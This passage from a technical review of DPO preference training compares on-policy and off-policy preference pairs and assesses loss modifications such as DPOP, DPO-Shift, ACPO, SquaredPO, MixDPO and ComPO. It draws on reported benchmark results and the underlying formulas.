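Pan and colleagues provide some support from a benchmark with known answers. When they replaced 10% of the UltraFeedback pairs using their sampling method, accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 80.8% to 82.2%. The gain is small, but it is an average over three training runs. TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, also has checkable answers, but the score there fell from 58.6 to 56.7. Checkable answers are therefore not enough to make on-policy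 pairs better.

### Training on both sources

If the two sources have different strengths, training on both might be better than choosing one. Li and Khashabi tested this with a mix of half on-policy and half off-policy pairs, without changing the total number of pairs. Their two starting models were Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and the supervised fine-tuned version of Tulu 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. HelpSteer2, in the table, is another public preference dataset.

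| Starting model | Dataset | Before DPO | Off-policy | On-policy | Half of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 | UltraFeedback | 8.5 | 14.2 | 15.2 | 20.6 |
| Tulu 3 | HelpSteer2 | 8.5 | 14.7 | 15.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama-3.1 | UltraFeedback | 24.4 | 27.9 | 27.3 | 29.4 |
| Llama-3.1 | HelpSteer2 | 24.4 | 24.8 | 25.1 | 29.1 |

On-policy and off-policy pairs always scored within one point of each other, and combining them scored higher than either every time. Li and Khashabi give the average improvement as 6.03 points, which matches the average for the two Tulu 3 rows, but the average over all four rows is about 4.5. The combination also had the highest average on eight other benchmarks, though by about one point or less. It outperformed two more complicated ways of combining the sources. One adds a KL penalty computed on the policy's samples, and the other samples from a blend of the starting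 model and the current policy.

More varied responses do not seem to explain the gain. Li and Khashabi tried to make Llama-3.1's samples more varied by raising the sampling temperature or prompting the model for a different answer each time. Scores fell from 26.9 at a temperature of 1 to 26.2 at 3, and to 21.4 when they prompted for different answers. Their reward model also rated these responses lower.

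A better explanation may be that the combination worked partly because the UltraFeedback responses were good. The reward model gave the combined data an average score of −3.39, compared with −9.44 for the policy's samples at a temperature of 1. Filtering experiments also support this explanation. Li and Khashabi kept between 10% and 50% of the UltraFeedback pairs, choosing them by total reward, by probability under the starting model, by the difference in reward between the two responses, or by how dissimilar the responses were. Choosing by total reward worked best except when they kept half of the pairs. Combining the best 40% with an equal number of on-policy pairs beat the unfiltered combination.

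The best proportion of on-policy pairs remains unclear. Li and Khashabi got the best results with equal shares of on-policy and off-policy pairs. Pan and colleagues, who warn that heavy use of on-policy data can make training unstable, tried only 10% and 20% and found almost no difference between the two. Sun and colleagues found that Llama-3 did best with on-policy pairs alone.

Developers of open models have not settled the matter either. Li and Khashabi list the developers of Tulu 3 among those who found that on-policy training brought little gain or even did worse. Pan and colleagues cite the same team in their warning about instability. According to Sun and colleagues, the developers of Qwen3 trained first on responses from other models and then on the model's own. The same order worked best for Zephyr, although Qwen3's developers used supervised fine-tuning instead of DPO for these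 stages.

### The quality of the chosen response

The quality of the responses can matter more than where they came from. Pan and colleagues trained the fine-tuned version of Tulu 3 on off-policy pairs built from their five levels of response quality. The scores in the table are for UltraFeedback prompts.

| Chosen response | Rejected response | AlpacaEval | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No DPO | No DPO | 12.7 | 46.8 |
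| Best | Worst | 36.5 | 62.2 |
| Best | Second-best | 33.6 | 58.7 |
| Second-best | Worst | 30.9 | 61.3 |
| Third | Worst | 26.7 | 58.0 |
| Fourth | Worst | 25.8 | 56.1 |

Improving the chosen response from the fourth level to the best, while always rejecting the worst response, raised the AlpacaEval score by 10.7 points. Lowering the rejected response from the second level to the worst, while always choosing the best response, raised the score by only 2.9 points.

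Improving the chosen response also widens the quality gap within a pair, so Pan and colleagues tested the two effects separately. When they improved the chosen responses and kept the gap about the same, the score rose by 7.1 or 8.7 points. When they widened the gap by changing only the rejected responses, it rose by 0.8 or 1.4 points. It therefore makes more sense for a developer with a limited budget to look for better chosen responses than for worse rejected ones.

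A theorem of Pan and colleagues helps explain why. Suppose that chosen and rejected responses are independent draws from two distributions, $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$. The policy that minimises the DPO loss is then

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

The formula favours responses that are common among the chosen responses and rare among the rejected ones. If the chosen responses are mediocre, it favours mediocre responses. Replacing bad rejected responses with worse ones makes little difference if neither kind appears among the chosen responses.

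The delta learning hypothesis holds that the difference in quality between two weak responses can be enough to improve a model. In the last row of the table, pairing the two lowest levels doubled the AlpacaEval score, which is consistent with the hypothesis. But many of the fourth-level responses may have been better than what the policy would have written. A proper test requires pairs in which both responses are worse than the policy's own.

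### Pairs that combine the policy with an outside model

To get good chosen responses, a developer can take them from a stronger model and use the policy's own samples as the rejected ones. Theory and experiments suggest that the result depends on how often the developer draws new samples.

Pan and colleagues analysed mixed pairs, in which the chosen response is fixed and the rejected response is sampled from the current policy. At a small $\beta$, the weight in the DPO gradient stays close to one half for every pair. The gradient term that lowers the probability of rejected responses then nearly vanishes, because its contributions from the policy's own random samples cancel on average. Training therefore approximates supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses, with a weak penalty for leaving the reference model, so the probability of the chosen responses should rise.

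The experimental results were consistent with this. On UltraFeedback, this form of DPO scored 37.6 on AlpacaEval, compared with 35.8 for supervised fine-tuning on the same chosen responses. With prompts from Open Assistant 2, another public dataset, the scores were 19.0 and 18.7, and results on the other benchmarks were similarly close. A developer who pairs a strong model's responses with fresh samples from the policy may therefore gain little over supervised fine-tuning, which doesn't require sampling from the policy.

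Mixed pairs that stay fixed during training can behave very differently. As the policy changes, its old samples no longer represent it, and the updates that lower their probability stop cancelling out. Such pairs made the model worse in experiments by D'Oosterlinck's team and gave the worst results in safety training by Wang, Chen and colleagues.

The formula for the ideal policy shows how large the effect of style could become. If the reference model writes the rejected responses, then $\pi_l=\pi_{\text{ref}}$. With $\beta=1$, the ideal policy reproduces the distribution of the chosen responses. With $\beta=0.1$, the ratio of chosen to rejected probabilities is raised to the tenth power. Suppose the stronger model opens 60% of its answers with a heading and the policy opens 50% that way. The ideal policy would then use a heading about 98% of the time. Real training moves toward this point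 but stops well before it.

### Comparing results between experiments

Scores from different groups are hard to compare, even when the groups use the same model and prompts. Li and Khashabi measured the Tulu 3 checkpoint at 8.5 on AlpacaEval before DPO, while Pan and colleagues measured it at 12.7. After DPO on off-policy pairs with UltraFeedback prompts, it scored 14.2 in Li and Khashabi's experiments and between 25.8 and 36.5 in Pan and colleagues' experiments. The training settings differed, and Pan and colleagues added responses from other models and sorted them by quality, so the comparison doesn't isolate one cause. But it suggests that the choice of off-policy pairs can change the score by far more than the one point Li and Khashabi found between on-policy and off-policy pairs for this model.

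Results also conflict for closely related models. Sun and colleagues found that, with UltraFeedback prompts, on-policy pairs beat off-policy pairs by 6.3 points for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Li and Khashabi found that on-policy pairs did 0.6 points worse than off-policy pairs for its successor, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Both models scored about 24 before DPO, so starting performance cannot explain the difference.

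The judge may explain some of the difference. Sun's team used PairRM, which has 0.4 billion parameters, while Li and Khashabi used a reward model with 27 billion. The choice of judge matters most for on-policy pairs, where the two responses are often close in quality. Sun's team also drew just two responses per prompt. Drawing more responses and choosing the best one improves the chosen response, so a gain from pairs made this way may not come from on-policy sampling itself.

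The size of any gain also depends on the quality of the off-policy pairs in the comparison. When Pan and colleagues replaced 10% of their off-policy pairs, the AlpacaEval score rose from 34.5 to 39.4 with high-quality chosen responses, but only from 25.8 to 27.7 with low-quality ones. The first gain shrinks from 4.9 points to 2.9 when measured against their best off-policy score, 36.5.

Controlling for answer length can also change the result. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, one round of off-policy training raised Llama-3's length-controlled score from 24.6 to 27.7 but lowered its raw win rate from 24.5 to 22.9. The trained model wrote shorter answers. Whether the training helped therefore depends on whether one trusts the length adjustment.

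### Whether chosen likelihood predicted performance

If on-policy pairs helped by preventing likelihood displacement, the policies that performed better should also have kept the likelihood of their chosen responses higher. These comparisons give little evidence about whether this happened, because their main results are benchmark scores and win rates. Tajwar and colleagues tracked the likelihood of chosen responses, but they compared training methods rather than sources of pairs.

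DPO lowered the likelihood of the chosen responses on AlpacaFarm and raised it on UltraFeedback, while supervised fine-tuning on those responses raised it on both. DPO still earned the higher reward on both datasets, so the direction of the change in likelihood did not indicate which method produced the better policy. This agrees with the chat results from Shi's team, in which moderate likelihoods went with the highest win rates.

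A good margin between the chosen and rejected responses was not a reliable sign of a better model either. Tang and colleagues found almost no correlation between how accurately a policy ranked pairs and the quality of its own responses. Their offline policies ranked pairs more accurately than their online policies but generated worse responses. To test whether displacement explains any of the difference between on-policy and off-policy pairs, a researcher would need to train copies of the same model separately on each kind, using the same judge and pairs of similar quality. The researcher would then measure each copy's performance and the likelihood it assigns to a shared set of good responses.

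## Changing the loss to protect the chosen response

Several groups have changed the DPO loss to penalize a fall in both responses' likelihoods, or to make the chosen response's likelihood fall less when the rejected one's is pushed down. Their formulas are easiest to compare using $\Delta_w$ and $\Delta_l$, the changes in log-probability of the chosen and rejected responses. In this notation, the DPO loss on one pair is $-\log\sigma\big(\beta(\Delta_w-\Delta_l)\big)$.

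### Holding the chosen response up

In *Smaug*, Pal and colleagues proposed DPO-Positive (DPOP), which penalises the policy when the chosen response becomes less likely than it was under the reference model. Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, give the loss on one pair as

$$-\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big[\Delta_w-\Delta_l-\lambda\max(0,\,-\Delta_w)\big]\Big).$$

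The last term is zero as long as the chosen response is at least as likely as at the start. Below that level, the term increases the weight on the fall in its log-probability from 1 to $1+\lambda$. In the earlier example with $\beta=0.1$, the chosen response's log-probability falls by 10, the rejected one's falls by 50, and the DPO loss drops from 0.693 to 0.018. With $\lambda=5$, the same changes raise the DPOP loss from 0.693 to 1.31.

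DPOP penalizes displacement but doesn't rule it out. If the rejected response falls by 100 instead of 50, the loss is 0.018 again. In general, the loss can still improve whenever the rejected response falls more than $1+\lambda$ times as far as the chosen one.

A simpler remedy adds the negative log-likelihood of the chosen response to the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}-\alpha\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x).$$

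Pang and colleagues trace this combination to *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (2024) and cite the developers of Llama 3 as also suggesting a supervised term. DPOP's extra push stops once the chosen response has returned to its starting probability, but the likelihood term keeps pushing throughout training. With $\beta=0.1$, the DPO push on the chosen response starts with a weight of 0.05, which shrinks to about 0.002 when the margin has grown by 40. If $\alpha=0.01$, the likelihood term is a fifth as strong as the DPO push at the start and more than five times as strong by then. Training gradually turns into supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses, which is desirable only if they are worth imitating.

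### Weakening the push against the rejected response

*DPO-Shift* leaves the chosen term alone and multiplies the rejected one by a number $f$ between 0 and 1:

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta(\Delta_w-f\,\Delta_l)\big).$$

A fall in both responses' probabilities now carries a small penalty, because the rejected response's fall no longer fully offsets the chosen response's. Each update also gives less weight to the rejected response's gradient. The table applies several remedies to the earlier example of gradient entanglement, in which the squared gradient norms are 4 and 9 and the inner product is 5. The DPOP rows assume that the chosen response's probability has already fallen below its starting level. Only the signs of the steps, not their sizes, are comparable between methods.

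| Update | Chosen | Rejected | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | −1 | −4 | +3 |
| DPOP, $\lambda=1$ | +3 | +1 | +2 |
| DPOP, $\lambda=5$ | +19 | +21 | −2 |
| DPO-Shift, $f=0.75$ | +0.25 | −1.75 | +2 |
| Gradients scaled to equal length | +0.33 | −0.50 | +0.83 |

A heavy DPOP penalty can raise the probability of the rejected response along with that of the chosen one, and in this example it also shrinks the margin. Yuan and colleagues suggested the method in the last row, which divides each response's gradient by its own norm. On a single pair, a small step with this method can't lower the chosen response's probability or raise the rejected one's, however similar the two gradients are. They also suggested applying the loss to a sparse selection of tokens, which would exclude some of the words the two responses share.

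A theorem in *DPO-Shift* describes the price of a smaller $f$. Compared with one DPO step, one DPO-Shift step changes the chosen log-probability by an extra amount proportional to

$$(1-f)\,\langle g_w,g_l\rangle,$$

and it changes a smoothed measure of how often the policy ranks pairs correctly by an amount proportional to

$$(1-f)\,\big(\langle g_w,g_l\rangle-\lVert g_l\rVert^2\big).$$

The first is positive when the two gradients point in similar directions, and the second is then usually negative. On UltraFeedback test pairs, with a fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, the first was positive for 71% of pairs and the second was negative for 82%. For the remaining 29%, the push against the rejected response doesn't hurt the chosen one, so weakening that push doesn't help the chosen response.

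The opposite change, setting $f=1.05$, soon made Llama 3 8B produce unreadable text. When $f$ is above 1, a policy can lower the loss by making both responses less likely together, and nothing in the formula limits how far this goes.

Even when $f$ is close to 1, DPO-Shift makes the chosen responses much more likely than DPO does. At $f=0.95$, the perplexity of the chosen responses in the UltraFeedback test set was 4.5, compared with 19.0 after DPO. Perplexity is the inverse of the geometric mean probability per token, so DPO-Shift gave each token about four times the probability on average. But the models' answers were no better on MT-Bench, where a judge model scores answers to two-turn questions out of 10. At the same $f$, Llama scored 6.44 with DPO-Shift and 6.51 with DPO, and Qwen 2 7B scored 6.88 with both.

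The *DPO-Shift* experiments covered 16 settings of $f$ for each model, including schedules that changed it during training. On MT-Bench, seven settings beat DPO for Llama and three for Qwen. The lowest value, 0.5, protects the chosen response most and gave the worst score for both models. In a separate test of win rates, DPO-Shift with $f$ near 1 consistently beat DPO. However, the judge also considered how close each answer was to the dataset's reference answer, which favours any method that keeps the policy near the chosen responses.

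Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ACPO*, replace the fixed $f$ with one that adapts during training. They work with models that read images, where they fear that probability lost from a correct description will go to guesses based on what texts usually contain. Their loss multiplies the rejected response's implicit reward $\hat r_l$ by

$$\hat\alpha=\frac{\hat r_w-\delta\,(|y_w|+|y_l|)}{\hat r_l},$$

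where $\hat r_w$ is the chosen response's implicit reward and the two lengths are in tokens. The optimiser treats $\hat\alpha$ as a constant. With $\delta=0.1$, a pair with 200 tokens in total has a target margin of 20. If the chosen reward is 10 and the rejected one is −20, the margin of 30 exceeds the target, and $\hat\alpha$ drops to 0.5.

This relaxation comes late for long responses. A pair whose implicit rewards already differ by 20 has a weight of about $2\times10^{-9}$ in the DPO gradient, so there is almost no push left to relax. Huang and colleagues compute the coefficient per batch, so it may mainly affect pairs that lag behind the rest of the batch. They also keep the coefficient between 0.3 and 0.95 in practice, so ACPO, like DPO-Shift, always pushes less hard than DPO.

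Huang and colleagues trained InternVL3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters on about 320,000 private pairs. Many of the captioning pairs were mixed, with GPT-4o writing the chosen response and the model itself writing the rejected one, sometimes without the image. Under DPO, the chosen responses' implicit reward rose, then fell to about +2, while under ACPO it settled near +10. Because $\beta$ was 0.1, a reward of +2 means that their log-probability ended about 20 above its starting level. Huang and colleagues call the decline likelihood displacement, but it doesn't meet the formal definition because the chosen responses ended more likely than they started.

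On POPE, which tests whether a model reports objects that aren't in the picture, DPO lowered the 14-billion-parameter model's score from 88.5 to 86.9, while ACPO raised it to 89.2. On MM-IFEval, which tests whether answers follow instructions, DPO raised the score from 0.48 to 0.50 and ACPO raised it to 0.57. The adaptive coefficient may account for only part of ACPO's improvement over DPO, because DPO-Shift with a fixed $f$ of 0.95 reached 89.0 on POPE.

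### Changing the penalty for leaving the reference model

Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, trace displacement partly to the KL penalty built into DPO. The KL divergence belongs to a family of measures called f-divergences, which have the form

$$D_f(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,f(t_y),\qquad t_y=\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

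The function $f$ here is unrelated to the number $f$ in DPO-Shift. Choosing $f(t)=t\log t$ gives the KL divergence. If the derivation of DPO is repeated with another suitable function, the loss on one pair becomes

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta f'(t_w)-\beta f'(t_l)\big),$$

where $f'$ is the derivative of $f$. For the KL divergence, $f'(t)=\log t+1$. The ones cancel and the result is ordinary DPO.

Earlier work required $f$ to be convex, meaning that its graph curves upwards everywhere, but Pipano and colleagues prove that this isn't necessary. For a smooth $f$ whose slope has a limit at zero, the derivation works exactly when $f'(t)$ goes to minus infinity as $t$ approaches zero. This condition guarantees that the best policy gives every response some probability.

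Their second condition is that, to avoid displacement, $f$ must have its minimum at $t=1$ or above. They show that the same loss also follows from a penalty that covers only the responses in the dataset. With KL, the penalty on each of these responses is smallest when $t=1/e$, or about 0.37, so it rewards the policy for making them less likely. If some response outside the data has at least as high a reward, every response in the data ends up with at most 37% of its original probability.

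Pipano and colleagues prove that this condition is necessary for resisting displacement, but not that it is sufficient. The theorem also describes optimal policies, not the path that training takes. A fall to 37% of the starting probability lowers the log-probability by 1, whereas the log-probability of chosen responses in the refusal experiment fell by about 50. The theorem allows larger falls but doesn't explain their size.

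Pipano and colleagues' own loss, SquaredPO, uses $f(t)=\tfrac12(\log t)^2$, which meets both conditions and isn't convex. Its derivative is $(\log t)/t$, so SquaredPO is DPO with $\beta$ divided by $t$, separately for each response. When the chosen response becomes less likely, its effective $\beta$ grows, which they expect to pull its probability back towards the reference model's.

The effective $\beta$ of the rejected response also grows, which may matter just as much. With $\beta=0.01$, a fall of 5 in the rejected log-probability puts about 7.4 inside $\sigma$, enough to bring the loss close to zero. DPO with the same $\beta$ needs a margin of about 740 to reach that value, so SquaredPO stops pushing the responses apart much sooner. It also discourages large gains in the chosen response. Because $(\log t)/t$ peaks at $t=e$, the loss starts to pull the chosen log-probability back down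 once it has risen by more than 1.

Pipano and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on Reddit summaries for four epochs. GPT-4 then compared each policy's summaries with those of the untrained model. The table also includes χPO, which uses a different f-divergence whose minimum is at about $t=0.57$.

| Epochs | SquaredPO | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.8% | 51.2% | 51.8% |
| 2 | 50.6% | 48.9% | 45.0% |
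| 4 | 51.0% | 48.3% | 34.7% |

Prolonged training made the model much worse with DPO but not with SquaredPO. Still, a win rate of 51% means that the SquaredPO policy was hardly better than the model it started from. After one epoch, SquaredPO scored almost the same as DPO on AlpacaEval (29.2 against 29.6) and MT-Bench. Pipano and colleagues used standard DPO settings and didn't tune them for their own loss, so SquaredPO might do better with tuning.

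Chosen responses still lost probability under SquaredPO, but much less than under DPO, and the decline was less persistent. Of the chosen responses that became less likely in the first epoch, 99.6% lost more probability in each of the next three epochs under DPO, compared with 4.2% under SquaredPO.

### Treating hard pairs differently

A developer can also keep the DPO loss for most pairs and use supervised fine-tuning for only the hardest ones, as Pang and colleagues do in MixDPO. They sort UltraFeedback pairs by the difference between the two responses' ratings and train with DPO on pairs with large differences first. They finish with supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses of the 7,387 pairs whose ratings differ by less than 0.5.

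On AlpacaEval, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, Llama-3-8B got a length-controlled score of 14.4 with MixDPO and 9.4 with DPO. Mistral 7B got 7.7 with MixDPO and 5.1 with DPO. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts, MixDPO did worse than DPO with Llama (16.6 against 20.4) and about the same with Mistral.

The gain depends heavily on which pairs receive supervised training. When Pang and colleagues swapped the hardest tenth of the pairs with the next hardest tenth, so that DPO trained on the hardest pairs, the AlpacaEval score fell to 8.7. Expanding the supervised stage to about half the dataset lowered the score to 3.8. MixDPO also scored below DPO when they sorted the pairs by a reward model's scores or by the distance between the two responses' embeddings.

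These results support treating some pairs differently, but not necessarily because of displacement. Two responses with similar ratings are similar in quality but don't necessarily share many words. Pairs with smaller rating differences tended to have responses that were further apart in the embedding space, which Pang and colleagues found counterintuitive and suspected was due to the embedding model. Another possible explanation for MixDPO's gain is that labels on nearly tied pairs are unreliable, and supervised training can work even when the label is wrong, as long as the chosen response is good.

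Chen and colleagues define hard pairs differently for ComPO, their method based on small random changes to the policy. A pair is hard if the reference model's log-probabilities for the two responses differ by at most 3. They first train with DPO on the other pairs. For each batch of hard pairs, they then test 1,600 or more random changes to the output layer and add them up, giving each change a sign that depends on whether it raised the average likelihood of the chosen responses and lowered that of the rejected ones. They keep only the largest entries of this sum, which correspond to roughly 1% of the output layer's weights.

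| Model | DPO on all pairs | DPO without hard pairs | DPO without hard pairs, then ComPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 9.7 | 9.4 | 11.7 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 24.1 | 23.9 | 26.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | 4.1 | 4.3 | 5.4 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 32.6 | 32.9 | 35.8 |

Removing the hard pairs made little difference to the AlpacaEval scores in the table, but using only the first 100 of those pairs with ComPO raised every model's score. The exception was Mistral-7B-Instruct's score on Arena-Hard, which dropped from 14.4 to 10.5. Chen and colleagues point out that the model's answers had become shorter and that Arena-Hard doesn't adjust for length.

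There is little evidence that ComPO works by preventing displacement. Chen and colleagues checked only one preference pair in each of two models. In the clearest case, the log-probability of the chosen response rose only slightly, from −46.76 to −46.73, and that of the rejected response fell slightly, from −47.41 to −47.52. ComPO normally changes only the output layer, which may itself limit displacement, since Razin and colleagues traced the displacement in their one-word experiments to changes in the hidden embeddings.

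In an online version of ComPO, the policy also generates unlabelled responses during training. ComPO uses them to estimate how far the policy has moved from the reference model and takes smaller steps as the distance grows. For Qwen3-4B-Base, this raised the AlpacaEval score from 16.2 to 17.4. On-policy samples can therefore help restrain training without labels from a judge.

### Whether a likelier chosen response makes a better model

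Pang and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of remedies on the same data. They trained Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback with each method and measured win rates on AlpacaEval.

| Training | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 3.7 | 10.2 |
| DPO | 9.4 | 16.8 |
| DPOP | 4.5 | 4.0 |
| DPO with a likelihood term | 4.3 | 8.5 |
| DPO on the half of the pairs that a CHES filter kept | 6.2 | 11.9 |
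| DPO on the 90% that a CHES filter kept | 8.1 | 13.9 |
| MixDPO | 14.4 | 36.7 |

DPOP and the likelihood term both did about five points worse than plain DPO. Pang and colleagues don't report the weights they gave the added terms, and a poor choice could explain part of the deficit. They also had an interest in their own method's success. Still, the order of the two older remedies matches the refusal experiment, where filtering by CHES also beat a supervised term. However, scoring 60,000 pairs for filtering took 50 minutes on eight H100 GPUs, longer than the 40 minutes of training.

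The quality of the chosen responses is a likely reason for the poor results. When Pang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on all of UltraFeedback's chosen responses, without contrasting them with rejected ones, its length-controlled score fell from 3.7 to 0.3. They suggest that these responses, though better than the rejected ones, were not good enough to imitate. If so, a loss term that keeps raising their likelihood would push the policy toward worse responses. The same fine-tuning slightly raised Mistral's score, from 2.4 to 2.9, so it doesn't harm every model.

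With off-policy pairs, this problem is worst when the policy already writes better responses than the dataset contains. The summarisation runs with SquaredPO may be an example. The Reddit summaries predate Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which probably writes better ones, so the best available result may have been leaving the model nearly unchanged. For such data, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues designed APO-down to lower the probability of both responses. Protecting the chosen response makes more sense when a stronger model wrote it, as in their revised pairs, or when it is a correct solution that the policy produced among failed attempts.

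Protecting the chosen response may help on tasks where few answers are right, such as mathematics. In the MixDPO experiments, DPO on UltraFeedback lowered Mistral's accuracy on the GSM8K school problems from 38.5% to 30.5%, while MixDPO kept it at 38.5%. Llama's accuracy instead rose from 47.5% to 52.5% with DPO and to 54% with MixDPO. The scores are all multiples of half a point, which suggests a sample of only 200 questions, so even Mistral's eight-point difference could be partly chance.

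The remedies are also hard to rank. Pang and colleagues left DPO-Shift out of their comparison, and Huang and colleagues left out DPOP and the likelihood term. The SquaredPO experiments compared that method only with DPO and χPO, and ComPO's gains come from an extra training stage after DPO or SimPO (another margin-based loss). Each of the newer methods has beaten DPO on at least one benchmark, but mostly in tests by the people who proposed it.
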